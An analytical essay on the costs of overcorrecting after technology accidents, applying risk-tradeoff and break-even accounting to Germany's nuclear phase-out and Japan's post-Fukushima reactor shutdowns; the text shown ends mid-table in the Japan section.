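# Measuring the hidden costs of overcorrection after a technology accident: nuclear phase-outs and lessons for AI governance

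## What overcorrection means and how its cost is counted

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off the north-eastern coast of Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. The earthquake damaged the plant's power supply lines, and the water wrecked much of its safety equipment. Without power, the operators could not cool the three reactors that had been running. The fuel in all three melted, hydrogen explosions damaged reactor buildings, and radioactive material escaped into the air and the sea. The authorities evacuated everyone within 20 kilometres and people in some areas further out, more than 100,000 in all. Many still could not go home in 2015, when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*. Every country with reactors had to decide whether to keep them running, strengthen them or shut them down. Many tested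 their plants against extreme natural hazards and added backup power. Germany decided to close its reactors permanently, which economists have since estimated to cost billions of dollars a year. By May 2012 Japan had no reactors running.

An overcorrection is a response to an accident whose total expected harm exceeds the expected harm it prevents. Expected harm is weighted by probability, so a one-in-ten chance of 1,000 deaths counts as 100 deaths. An undercorrection is a response too weak for the risk that the accident revealed. The same country can make both mistakes with the same technology. Well before 2011, floods and other natural hazards at nuclear plants around the world had exceeded what the designers had planned for, and some had shown that water could disable safety systems. The Tokyo Electric Power Company, which operated Fukushima Daiichi, had run trial calculations that produced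 flood levels similar to those of March 2011. It was still evaluating them when the tsunami struck, and it had added no protection.

Judging a ban takes one more step than judging a safety measure such as a sea wall, because a ban removes a technology but not the need it served. Households still need light and heat after the reactors close. They either get them from a substitute or pay more and use less, and either can harm people. The cost of the ban therefore depends as much on the substitute as on the technology withdrawn.

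### One risk against another

The terms for this comparison come from John Graham and Jonathan Wiener's 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*. The target risk is the one a measure aims to reduce, and countervailing risks are those the measure creates or raises. Graham and Wiener wanted regulators to weigh the two together and seek the lowest total risk.

Car airbags show how reducing one risk can increase another. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, cited US government figures showing that passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children since their introduction. ("Iatrogenic" describes harm caused by medical treatment.) A regulator could require weaker airbags, which would kill fewer children but save fewer adults. Graham and Wiener drew such choices as a curve called the risk protection frontier. Each point on it is a combination of protection against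 the two risks that is possible with present means, and moving along the curve gives more protection against one risk but less against the other. A better design or rule pushes the whole curve outward. For airbags, this meant putting children in the back seat and fitting bags that adjust to the person in front of them, as Wiener (2020) recounts in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*. Similarly, a sea wall at a reactor on a dangerous coast could lower the risk of an accident without burning coal.

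Regulators often miss side effects because an agency has one mission and limited legal powers, the people who bear the side effects have no voice in its proceedings, and analysis takes time and money. Wiener wanted officials to minimize the combined total of what they spend studying side effects and the harm from those they miss, which does not require studying every one. He also thought it almost certain that three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm overall.

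The framework can still be biased against regulation in practice. Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, objected that analysts who look for a rule's side harms leave out its side benefits. They are right that side benefits should be counted, and Wiener agrees. A country that closes its reactors also stops producing nuclear waste and removes a target for terrorists, so an estimate that leaves out these benefits overstates the net harm of the closure.

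### The precautionary principle

Many governments and treaties apply the precautionary principle, the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry, to uncertain dangers. Its versions vary greatly in strength. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

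In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) accepts the weak version of the principle but rejects the strong one, which he says "leads in no direction at all" because most decisions carry risks on every side. For example, nuclear reactors carry some chance of catastrophe, so the strong version seems to require a ban. But a country without reactors will probably burn more fossil fuel, which harms health and warms the climate, so the principle also forbids the ban. Sunstein argues that the principle seems to give clear advice only to people who overlook part of the problem.

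The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out several replies that defenders of precaution make to this criticism. One is that regulators repeatedly ignored early warnings because proof was missing. By the time science had firmly tied asbestos to lung disease, for example, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. Sunstein also uses asbestos, to point out that its substitutes carry risks too. Governments did act too late on asbestos, but even so, a ban needs to be checked against the risks of whatever replaces the material.

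A more theoretical defence starts from ignorance. Weighing harms by probability requires probabilities, and sometimes nobody has them. A decision-maker might then follow the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied everywhere, the rule gives silly results. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, maximin picks the first, and gives up a possible gain of eight to avoid a possible loss of one. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore confines it to cases that meet four conditions:

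- nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence;
- the decision-makers care little for gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects could end in outcomes nobody could accept;
- those outcomes are realistic.

Reactors fit these conditions for maximin poorly. They have run for decades, so we can estimate at least roughly how often they have accidents, and the worst outcome of the "safe" choice may include deaths from coal smoke. Newer technologies more easily meet the first condition, that the probabilities are unknown. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, named for the economist Frank Knight's distinction between measurable risk and true uncertainty, accepts that such ignorance is real but finds serious problems with using maximin to deal with it.

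Defenders of precaution have their strongest argument when the harm is irreversible. Societies usually learn from accidents and adjust their rules, but nobody can learn from an event that ends civilisation. Wiener, who otherwise criticises single-minded precaution, thinks such extreme risks make the strongest case for acting in advance. He adds that the precautions may also carry catastrophic risks, which still need to be assessed.

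### The accounting

With these terms in place, the cost of a response to an accident comes down to one line:

*net cost = harm from substitutes + added private cost − expected accident harm avoided − other benefits*

Harm from substitutes covers illness, death and environmental damage. Added private cost is the increase in what producers and consumers pay, for example because fuel is more expensive. If the result is positive, the response is an overcorrection.

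The line mixes deaths with money, so analysts need an exchange rate. They use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death and is easy to misread as the price of a person. Sunstein (2014) explains it with an example in *The Limits of Quantification*. If 100,000 people would each pay at most $90 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. Much of the evidence comes from the extra pay that workers get in dangerous jobs, but Sunstein doubts that a car worker can know the risks of his workplace well enough to bargain over them. What people are willing to pay may also be a poor guide to how much they would gain. A VSL of $9 million is a convention that allows comparison, and a conclusion that reverses when the figure changes by a third deserves little confidence.

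Counting the deaths is harder than assigning them a monetary value, because death certificates do not name a replacement power plant as the cause. Researchers estimate how many people would have died without the measure, called the counterfactual, and subtract that number from the deaths that occurred to get the excess deaths. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so researchers often estimate it from places that the measure affected less. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) compares Japanese regions where electricity prices rose by very different amounts after the reactors stopped, and attributes at least 1,280 deaths in 21 cities to the higher prices. That figure would be too high if something else had made cold weather deadlier in the high-price regions at the same time and the analysis had not adjusted for it.

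The worst-known number is usually the probability of another accident. Some algebra gets round part of the difficulty. Let *C* be the measure's net cost before counting any avoided accident, that is, harm from substitutes plus added private cost minus other benefits. Let *L* be the loss from one accident and *p* the probability of an accident that the measure removes. The expected accident harm avoided is then *p* × *L*, and

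*net cost = C − pL*

This is zero when *pL* = *C*, which gives the break-even probability:

*p\* = C / L*

The measure is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of an accident by more than *p\**, and an overcorrection if by less. People who disagree about the exact risk can still agree on whether the reduction is larger or smaller than *p\**.

An invented country has ten reactors, and an accident abroad has frightened its public. Engineers put the chance of a severe accident at 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, or about 0.1% a year for all ten, and one such accident would cost $220 billion. If the country closes the reactors and burns coal, air pollution kills an expected 150 more people a year. At $9 million each, those deaths are valued at $1.35 billion. Fuel costs another $1 billion, and the country saves $0.15 billion on waste, so *C* is $2.2 billion a year and *p\** is 1%. If it burns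 natural gas instead, the expected deaths fall to 30 and the fuel bill rises to $1.2 billion, so *C* is $1.32 billion. The country could also keep the reactors and halve the accident risk by building sea walls for $50 million a year.

| Response | *C* per year | Break-even *p\** | Probability removed | Result per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close, burn coal | $2.20 billion | 1.0% | 0.1% | net cost of $1.98 billion |
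| Close, burn gas | $1.32 billion | 0.6% | 0.1% | net cost of $1.10 billion |
| Build sea walls | $0.05 billion | 0.023% | 0.05% | net gain of $0.06 billion |

In this country both closures are overcorrections, and doing nothing would be an undercorrection because the walls are worth more than they cost. But whether closure is an overcorrection depends on the engineers' figure. If the accident abroad showed that they had been wrong by a factor of ten, closing the reactors and burning coal would break even, and closing them and burning gas would have a net benefit.

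The comparison also depends on attitudes to disaster. Sunstein notes that most people prefer a sure loss of $20 to a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. If a government shared this preference and counted the accident at, say, twice its dollar loss, the break-even point for coal would fall to 0.5%, still five times the risk that closure removes.

Regulators use the same reasoning when a benefit has no price. The US Department of Transportation's 2014 rule on rear-view cameras was expected to cost between $546 million and $620 million, while its measured benefits were only $265 million to $396 million. The department went ahead, citing among other things the lifelong anguish of parents who back over their own children. On Sunstein's reading, the unpriced benefits had to be worth roughly $200 million or more to justify the rule, and officials could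 debate whether they were.

### Why substitutes' victims get little notice

News reports can name and show the victims of an accident, which happens in one place on one day. Deaths from coal smoke or cold homes are spread over years and across a country, and they come from heart and lung diseases that were already common, so even the victims' families do not know the cause. Statistical estimates of excess deaths do not identify individual victims, and Wiener points out that public concern tends to focus on a single identified victim.

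Psychologists add a second mechanism, the availability heuristic, in which people judge an event's likelihood by how easily they can recall an example. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how this habit can reinforce itself. After a striking event, some people voice alarm. Others who know little about the risk take the alarm as evidence, and still others go along to avoid disapproval. As more people repeat the fear, it comes to mind more easily and seems more plausible. Activists and companies can set off such cascades on purpose. Environmental groups pointed to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl to win tighter rules, and corporations publicised huge punitive damages awards to win limits on lawsuits.

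Following the crowd in this way can be quite rational for an ill-informed person. Kuran and Sunstein also think cascades often do good by forcing attention onto problems that officials have neglected for years. They worry about cases where the alarm is mistaken and becomes entrenched in law, and they want civil servants to be better insulated from sudden public demands.

Availability can also lead people to underestimate a risk when no accident comes to mind. Before 2011, according to the IAEA, people in Japan widely assumed that the country's reactors were so safe that an accident on the scale of Fukushima was "simply unthinkable". The operators accepted the assumption, and neither the regulators nor the government challenged it. No Japanese rule required plants to reassess their exposure to earthquakes and floods as knowledge improved.

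## Germany's nuclear phase-out after Fukushima

Germany had already decided to give up nuclear power before Fukushima. In 1986 fallout from Chernobyl reached much of the country and gave a protest movement that dated from the 1970s a national cause. The Social Democrats and the Greens formed a government in 1998. In 2000 it concluded an agreement that banned new reactors and limited existing ones to 32 years of operation, so the last would have closed around 2022 (Jacques Delors Institute, 2025). In 2010 Angela Merkel's centre-right government extended the reactors' lives, which moved the final closure into the 2030s.

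About 250,000 people protested across Germany in the weeks after the Fukushima accident. On 15 March 2011, four days after the tsunami, the government took eight older reactors off line for testing. By the end of May it had decided that those eight would never restart and that the other nine would close by the end of 2022. After Russia cut its gas deliveries, the chancellor decided in October 2022 to keep the last three reactors running until the following spring, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*. They closed on 15 April 2023.

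The 2011 decision mostly restored the plan of 2000, which makes the counterfactual harder to choose. Because of the accident, Germany lost roughly ten years of output from each reactor relative to the 2010 extension. It lost much less relative to the 2000 agreement, under which a reactor that started up in the late 1970s would have reached its 32-year limit around 2010 anyway. The main estimates assume that the reactors would have kept running, so they measure the cost of leaving nuclear power early. That cost is entirely due to Fukushima only if no later government would have reversed the extension.

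### Modelling the power plants that filled the gap

The best-known estimate comes from a working paper, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha 2020), which put the cost at about $12 billion a year and 1,100 deaths. The peer-reviewed version, published under the same title (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha 2022), gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The working paper is still worth following in detail because it breaks the total into parts that a reader can check.

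Comparing Germany before and after the reactor closures would be misleading because other conditions also changed. Between 2010 and 2017 coal became much cheaper, the capacity of wind, solar and hydroelectric plants doubled, and the wholesale price of electricity fell from about $71 to $42 per megawatt-hour. Output from coal plants hardly changed, but it might have fallen if the reactors had stayed open. Jarvis and colleagues therefore estimated how each power plant would have operated if the ten reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017 had kept running.

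1. They trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on about 4.5 million hourly records from 2015 to 2017. From demand, weather, running costs and the supply of cheaper power, it predicts how much of its capacity each plant uses in a given hour. They treated each cross-border connection as another plant, which "produces" when Germany imports.
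2. They estimated the missing nuclear output by assuming that the closed reactors would have run at 80% of capacity on average, with less in summer, when operators do maintenance.
3. They ran the model twice for every hour, once with the demand that the other plants really had to meet and once with that demand reduced by the missing nuclear output. The difference between the two runs is the effect of the closures.
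4. They converted the extra output into fuel burned, and the fuel into emissions. For carbon dioxide they used industry figures for the carbon intensity of each fuel. For sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and soot they used the emission rates that plants report to the European Union.
5. They converted the pollution into deaths with existing estimates of the health damage per tonne from coal plants, and the deaths into money with a VSL of $7.9 million. They valued each tonne of carbon dioxide at $50.

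The model explained 61% of the variation in plants' hourly output and 93% of the variation in their annual output when tested on data withheld from its training, compared with 37% and 63% for an ordinary linear regression. The annual score matters more here because the costs are annual. But hourly records for single plants do not exist before 2015, so the predictions for the first four years assume that plants behaved then as they did later. The method also yields no standard errors, so the $12 billion estimate has no confidence interval.

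The second step probably overstates the loss a little. Two of the eight reactors that the government stopped in March 2011 were already out of service. In the model's no-closure Germany, reactors produce 139.4 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, while the real ones produced 134.7 TWh in 2010. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, and Germany generated about 550 of them that year.)

### What replaced the reactors

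The closures cut nuclear generation by 53.2 TWh a year, 38% of what the reactors would otherwise have produced. Hard coal replaced 28.5 TWh of this, gas 8.3 TWh and lignite (soft brown coal) 6.1 TWh. Germany remained a net exporter of electricity, but its net exports fell by 10.2 TWh. Carbon dioxide emissions rose by 36.3 million tonnes a year, or 13%.

| Item | Change per year |
|---|---|
| Running costs of power plants, and imports | +$1.6 billion |
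| Climate damage from carbon dioxide | +$1.8 billion |
| Deaths from air pollution (about 1,100) | +$8.7 billion |
| Illness from air pollution | +$0.2 billion |
| Nuclear waste and accident risk avoided | −$0.2 billion |
| Net cost (the parts do not add exactly because of rounding) | $12.2 billion |

Hard coal caused about 900 of the 1,100 deaths. The estimate leaves out pollution from foreign plants that increased output to supply Germany, which lowers the total.

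The phase-out raised wholesale electricity prices by only 3.9%, and the wholesale price makes up about a quarter of a household's bill. Germany therefore had little of the harm that Neidell and colleagues found in Japan, where higher electricity prices led people to heat their homes less. The harm in Germany came from air pollution from fossil-fuel power plants.

The closures also cut nuclear operators' profits by about $1.6 billion a year and raised those of lignite and hard coal plants by about $0.7 billion combined. The four companies that owned the reactors also owned many fossil-fuel plants, and Jarvis and colleagues suggest that this softened their opposition to the policy.

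### Why the published figure is lower

In *Out of phase*, an article for general readers, Deschenes (2022) describes two features of the published analysis that help explain the lower figure. The data run to 2019 instead of 2017, and the analysis allows for the possibility that the closures sped up investment in renewables. The second change cannot account for much of the gap, because a version of the working paper's analysis with faster renewables lowered the total by only $1.8 billion, to $10.4 billion.

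At the 2017 average exchange rate of about $1.13 to the euro, the published range is $3.4 billion to $9.0 billion. The low end is below the result of every test in the working paper, so the revision must also have changed the estimated number of deaths, the value assigned to each death, or both. The number of deaths cannot be calculated from the range without knowing the value of a statistical life (VSL) used. At $7.9 million per death, a total of $3.4 billion implies at most 450 deaths a year, even if the closures added no fuel or climate costs. At $3 million per death, the maximum is 1,200. The figure of 1,100 deaths comes from the working paper and should not be paired with the published cost.

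### How likely an accident would have to be

Jarvis and colleagues asked how likely an accident would have to be to justify the closures. This break-even probability is *p\* = C / L*, where *C* is the cost of the closures and *L* is the loss from an accident. To estimate *C*, they assumed that without the 2011 decision the reactors would have closed in the same order, with the last closing in 2032 instead of 2022. The decision therefore reduces nuclear output for 21 years, from 2011 to 2032, which costs about $250 billion at $12 billion a year.

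For *L* they took the cost of Fukushima. The Japan Center for Economic Research, a private institute, estimated in 2019 that the accident would cost between 35 trillion and 80 trillion yen over forty years, or $330 billion to $750 billion. Japanese society as a whole bears most of that, and the plant's owner only a small part. Using the upper figure, which favours closure,

*p\* = $250 billion / $750 billion ≈ 0.33*

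The closures break even only if keeping the reactors running would have carried a one-in-three chance of an accident like Fukushima in Germany by 2032. With the lower estimate of the accident's harm, the chance would have to be about three in four.

For the actual risk, the working paper cites Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, who estimated from past accidents that the world's reactors have a 50% chance of an event at least as large as Fukushima every 60 to 150 years. If the risk is constant over time, that is a rate of about 0.46% to 1.16% a year for the whole world. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors in 2011. Over 21 years its share comes to

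*0.46% × 0.04 × 21 ≈ 0.4%*, and *1.16% × 0.04 × 21 ≈ 1.0%*

Even this overstates the benefit of the closures, because it counts every German reactor as shut for the whole period. Jarvis and colleagues also think German reactors were safer than the world average. But people in Japan believed the same about their reactors before 2011, so using the world average is more cautious.

The next table repeats the calculation for lower costs, including one case that counts only the extra $1.6 billion for fuel and imports. The last column shows how much an accident would have to cost for closure to break even if the chance of an accident were 1%, the top of the estimated range.

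| Cost used | Per year | Over 21 years | Break-even chance of a $750 billion accident | Accident cost needed at a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper | $12 billion | $250 billion | 33% | $25 trillion |
| Published, high end | $9.0 billion | $190 billion | 25% | $19 trillion |
| Published, low end | $3.4 billion | $71 billion | 9.5% | $7 trillion |
| Fuel and imports only | $1.6 billion | $34 billion | 4.5% | $3.4 trillion |

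Germany's GDP was about $3.7 trillion in 2017. An accident near a large German city might well cost more than Fukushima. But for the phase-out to break even at the low end of the published range, such an accident would have to cost more than nine times the highest Fukushima estimate, or accidents would have to be ten times as frequent as estimated. Accident rates are estimated from a handful of events, so an error that large is possible, though nothing in the record of German reactors suggests it.

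### How many people the coal smoke killed

Deaths account for over 70% of the working paper's total, and they are also its least certain part.

The VSL is easier to vary. The $7.9 million estimate for Germany comes from Viscusi and Masterman (2017), *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, which puts the average for rich countries at $6.4 million. A newer OECD review, *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, found an average of $5.5 million across the studies it pooled. Using that average with the working paper's death estimate would lower the yearly cost to about $9.8 billion. Jarvis and colleagues tried an older OECD figure for Germany of about $3 million, among the lowest they had seen, and got a yearly cost of $6.4 billion.

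The number of deaths is harder to test. The damage per tonne comes partly from *Last Gasp*, a report by the campaign Europe Beyond Coal that covers about a tenth of the German plants in the data. For the others, Jarvis and colleagues used the nearest plant with an estimate, typically 14 kilometres away. They also made a second estimate without these figures, by measuring how readings at air-pollution monitors near each plant rose and fell with the plant's output. Applying the results to people living within 20 kilometres gave 493 deaths a year. The estimated damage is $4.3 billion in the paper's text and $4.7 billion in its tables, and either figure brings the total to around $8 billion.

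The second estimate should be too low because it misses everyone who lives further away, about 92% of the population. But another flaw may push it up, because the regression adjusts for the season and the year but not for the wind. When the wind drops, wind turbines stop and coal plants run harder, and pollution from cars and heating also lingers near the ground. Some of the traffic's pollution may therefore be attributed to power plants. This suspicion is supported by the readings for carbon monoxide and nitrogen dioxide, which rose with plants' output, while those for sulphur dioxide, which coal plants emit in large amounts, did not.

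Two outside studies suggest that the main estimate is too high. *Burden of disease in Germany attributed to ambient particulate matter pollution*, an analysis of 2019 data, attributes 27,040 deaths to fine particles in outdoor air from all sources. Jarvis and colleagues attribute about 8,550 deaths a year to fossil-fuel power plants alone, nearly a third of that number, even though traffic, farming, industry and home heating also pollute the air. The two figures cover different years and pollutants, so they need not match exactly.

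Liebig-Gonglach, Neunhäuserer and colleagues (2023), in *Environmental Burden of Disease*, offer a closer comparison, based on a simulation of how emissions from Germany's coal plants spread and reacted in the air in 2015. They counted years of life lost instead of deaths, and attributed 6,412 years to fine particles from hard coal and 7,866 to those from lignite, about 14,300 in total. The working paper attributes about 7,900 deaths a year to the same two fuels. Both estimates could be right only if victims lost less than two years of life on average, but an 80-year-old German can expect to live about eight more. At eight years per death, the 14,300 years come to about 1,800 deaths. The same method gives about 2,400 deaths from nitrogen dioxide, but the two death counts cannot be added because they overlap.

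Part of the gap arises because Liebig-Gonglach and colleagues counted only selected diseases among people over 25 in Germany, which leaves out deaths from smoke that crossed the border. If the whole gap were an error, the closures would have caused roughly 260 to 350 deaths a year instead of 1,100, and the yearly cost would be about $6 billion, which is within the published range. The conclusion about the closures holds either way. Even with no deaths counted, as in the last row of the table above, the closures would be justified only if the accident risk were more than four times the highest estimate.

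### The emissions cap and the growth of renewables

The $1.8 billion for climate damage is open to a different objection. Power plants in the European Union need a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the EU limits the number of permits. When German coal plants used more of them, fewer remained for everyone else, so emissions elsewhere should have fallen. Under a strict cap, the closures would have raised the price of permits without adding to climate damage. The real cap was looser because there was a large surplus of permits for much of the 2010s. A 2018 reform provided for cancelling part of that surplus, so extra coal burning that used up surplus permits also meant that fewer would be cancelled. The true figure probably lies between zero and $1.8 billion. This objection does not apply to the harm that air pollution from coal plants does to people living downwind.

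Supporters of the phase-out often argue that it pushed Germany into building wind and solar power faster. After the 2011 decision, the government raised its 2020 target for renewables from 30% to 35% of electricity. In one version of their estimate, Jarvis and colleagues credited the closures with that whole increase, about 30 TWh a year by the end of the decade, which lowered their total to $10.4 billion. In that version, fossil-fuel plants produced only about 5 TWh less a year on average, compared with the 53 TWh that the reactors no longer supplied.

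A more recent study, *Nuclear phase-out* (Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi, 2025), follows emissions for longer. It compares Germany with a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of other countries with nuclear power that closely tracked Germany's emissions from 1990 to 2010. Czechia makes up about half of it and the Netherlands almost a third. After 2011 the real Germany emitted more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than the synthetic one. The gap narrowed from 2017, had almost vanished by 2021, and stayed within the normal margin in 2022 and 2023, as the last reactors closed. Loiacono and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the growth of renewables and conclude that the environmental harm from the exit was temporary.

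Their result is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems. If Germany had built the same wind and solar plants and kept its reactors, it would have burned less coal than it actually did, and less than the synthetic Germany. Catching up with Czechia and the Netherlands therefore does not show that the closed reactors no longer mattered. The outcome they measured also includes fuel for cars, factories and home heating. In their second statistical test, the significant increase after 2011 came from oil, which generates very little German electricity, and the test did not show the increase in coal. They also note that Renuart and Li, who used the synthetic method on total emissions up to 2019, found an effect that did not fade.

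If the harm stopped after seven years, the cost would be $84 billion on the working paper's figures, or $24 billion at the low end of the published range. The break-even chance of a $750 billion accident would be 11% or 3%, respectively, still above the estimated 0.4% to 1%.

### Counting the whole exit

The published estimate of €3 billion to €8 billion ends in 2019, when seven reactors were still running or had only just closed. Two later estimates cover the rest of the exit but differ widely. In a 2025 preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues calculate that Germany could have avoided 230 million tonnes of greenhouse gases and 5,800 deaths. WePlanet, a campaign group that favours nuclear power, puts the figures at about 950 million tonnes and 24,000 deaths by March 2026 in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*.

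Both estimates imply about 25 deaths per million tonnes, so they differ almost entirely in how much fossil fuel they assume the reactors would have displaced. The working paper's figure of 36.3 million tonnes a year, extended from March 2011 to April 2023, would give about 440 million tonnes, which is between the two estimates' totals. The total is higher if the reactors are assumed to have longer lifetimes, or to have replaced coal rather than imports or gas. The counterfactual also becomes less certain with each further year, since Germany might by now have built fewer wind farms or closed its coal plants sooner if it had kept its reactors.

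*What if Germany had invested in nuclear power* (2024) compares German energy policy from 2002 to 2022 with a policy of investing in nuclear power instead. It estimates that the actual policy cost €696 billion, including subsidies. Because the comparison starts nine years before Fukushima, it provides little evidence about whether Germany overreacted to that accident.

Most of these estimates also leave out the cost of greater dependence on Russian fuel, which became obvious in 2022. When Russia invaded Ukraine that year, Germany was importing 55% of its natural gas and more than half of its hard coal from Russia (Deschenes, 2022). The closed reactors would have replaced some of both. The value of that fuel at 2022's very high gas prices would have to be calculated separately and added to the cost of closure.

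### German replies and public support

German defenders of the phase-out have mostly answered a different worry, that it would make electricity expensive or unreliable. The German Institute for Economic Research (DIW, 2021) pointed out that electricity prices rose by a few euros per megawatt-hour after the closures of March 2011 and soon returned to their earlier level. The Berlin think tank Agora Energiewende (2021) noted that Germany regularly had the lowest wholesale prices in Europe outside Scandinavia, and that the average customer lost power for only 12.2 minutes in 2019, the least since records began. In a 2014 review of the policy's first years, the economists Kunz and Weigt called its effects modest.

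DIW was right about prices and reliability, and Jarvis and colleagues also found a small price effect. But most of the cost in the working paper comes from air pollution, which low electricity prices do not offset. DIW also argued that new renewables cost less than new reactors, but the choice in 2011 was about existing reactors, which cost about $10 per megawatt-hour to run, compared with $54 or more for coal and gas in 2010. Keeping them would have required investment of perhaps €500 million each, or about $10 billion for all seventeen. That is less than the working paper's $12 billion estimate of the annual cost of the closures, though it equals about three years of costs at the low end of the published range.

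DIW's remaining argument is that closing reactors reduces the danger to people and the environment. That is true, but the main dispute is over how much the reduction is worth. Jarvis and colleagues assumed a combined cost of $3 per megawatt-hour for accidents and waste, in line with earlier estimates of €1 to €4. When they raised it to $30, the benefit of closure grew to about $2 billion a year. That is far below the working paper's $12 billion, but more than half of the low end of the published range.

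The same economists judged that only extreme risk aversion would justify a government's accepting the closures' higher expected cost to rule out a catastrophe. Using the working paper's figures, a government would have to weight the loss from an accident at least 33 times as heavily as its dollar cost, or nearly ten times using the low end of the published figures.

Yet in a 2015 survey 81% of people in Germany supported the phase-out. Jarvis and colleagues suspect that people overestimate the chance of a nuclear accident and know little about the harm coal smoke does. Ignorance may explain much of the support. But the published cost, shared among 82 million people, is only about €37 to €98 each per year, and many Germans might knowingly pay that to live without reactors. They were already paying for the growth of renewables, which cost €26 billion in 2017, more than €300 per person. Counting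 relief from fear as a benefit could close the gap between costs and benefits at the low end of the range. Respondents were not asked what they would pay, or told that other people would die as a result of the phase-out.

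## Japan's reactor shutdown and evacuation

Japan's reactors stopped one after another, without a government decision to close them like Germany's. Japan had 54 reactors in March 2011, and 37 were running when the earthquake struck. The earthquake and tsunami stopped those on the north-east coast. In May the prime minister asked Chubu Electric to stop its Hamaoka plant, which is in an area where a large undersea earthquake is likely within thirty years. The other reactors ran until their next routine inspection, which Japanese law required about every 13 months.

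Reactors stayed off after their inspections. The government now required a "stress test", a simulation of how severe an earthquake or tsunami a reactor could survive before its fuel was damaged. Operators had to do the first phase while the reactor was already offline for inspection, so no reactor could pass before shutting down (World Nuclear News, *Last Japanese reactor in outage*). In April 2012 the government approved restarts for two reactors at Ohi, but local residents and administrations blocked them (DW, *Nuclear power off in Japan*). On 5 May the last working reactor, Tomari 3, shut down for maintenance, leaving Japan without nuclear power for the first time in 42 years (The Japan Times, 2012). The two Ohi reactors later ran from July 2012 to September 2013, after which no reactor operated until August 2015.

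### Why restarts took years

Japan's reactors had gradually gone offline with no settled criteria for restarting them. A new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), took over in 2012 and issued its safety standards in July 2013, 28 months after the accident. Operators applied that month to restart twelve reactors. Sendai 1 was running 25 months later, while Tomari 3 waited 12 years for approval. The 15 reactors that have restarted took a median of almost five years from application to restart, based on dates in the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*.

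Part of the delay came from a rule Japan lacked before 2011, which lets the NRA require plants that have already passed review to account for new knowledge about hazards. In 2019 the NRA ordered changes at seven reactors after a new analysis of a dormant volcano. It also gave operators five years to build a backup facility that could keep a reactor under control after a terrorist attack. Mihama 3 restarted in June 2021 but stopped again that October because its backup facility had missed the deadline.

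Under agreements with local governments, operators also need local consent to restart reactors. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on the west coast, the NRA approved the basic design of units 6 and 7 in 2017, but later banned the plant from operating because of security failures. It lifted the ban in December 2023, and the prefectural assembly cleared the way for a restart two years later.

Courts also shut down reactors. In March 2016, weeks after Takahama 3 restarted with NRA approval, a district court halted units 3 and 4, and a higher court took a year to lift the order. The Hiroshima High Court stopped Ikata 3 in 2017 and again in 2020.

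By late 2026, 15 of Japan's 33 operable reactors had restarted. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, the most recent, came back in January 2026 and was the first to restart for the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the operator of Fukushima Daiichi. Operators had applied to restart ten more, but three of those applications have failed:

- The NRA refused Tsuruga 2 in November 2024 because of a possible active fault beneath it.
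- Chubu Electric withdrew its applications for Hamaoka 3 and 4 in September 2026, after the discovery that it had falsified earthquake data, as *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026) reports.

Several of the reactors still shut down are years from restarting. Builders found defects in the foundations of the sea wall at Tokai 2, and the operator now expects to finish its safety work in February 2029 instead of December 2026 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026). TEPCO had already put off Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7 to 2029 or 2030, according to the US Energy Information Administration. In November 2026, TEPCO announced a delay of more than a year because work on the anti-terrorism facility was behind schedule (Haberler, 2026). Nuclear power supplied about 30% of Japan's electricity before the accident and 8% in 2023. The government wants about 20% by 2040.

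### Higher prices and cold homes

Japan replaced most of the lost nuclear output with imported gas, coal and oil, which cost far more than uranium for the same amount of electricity. The government estimated that the extra fuel cost an average of 3.1 trillion yen a year from 2011 to 2014, about 0.65% of GDP. Neidell and colleagues studied how part of this cost raised household electricity bills, then used death records from 2007 to 2014 to examine whether the higher bills affected mortality.

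Until 2016, each of Japan's ten electricity regions had a single supplier, which needed the industry ministry's permission to change household prices. Before the accident, prices in the ten regions moved almost together. Afterwards, they rose in one or two steps in each region, and the dates and amounts differed between regions.

| Region | Nuclear share, 2010 | Price rise, Jan 2011 to Dec 2014 | Hours below 0°C per year |
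|---|---|---|---|
| Hokkaido | 44% | 33% | 2,011 |
| Kansai | 44% | 29% | 31 |
| Tokyo | 28% | 38% | 43 |
| Chugoku | 3% | 15% | 82 |
| Okinawa | 0% | 14% | not in the sample |

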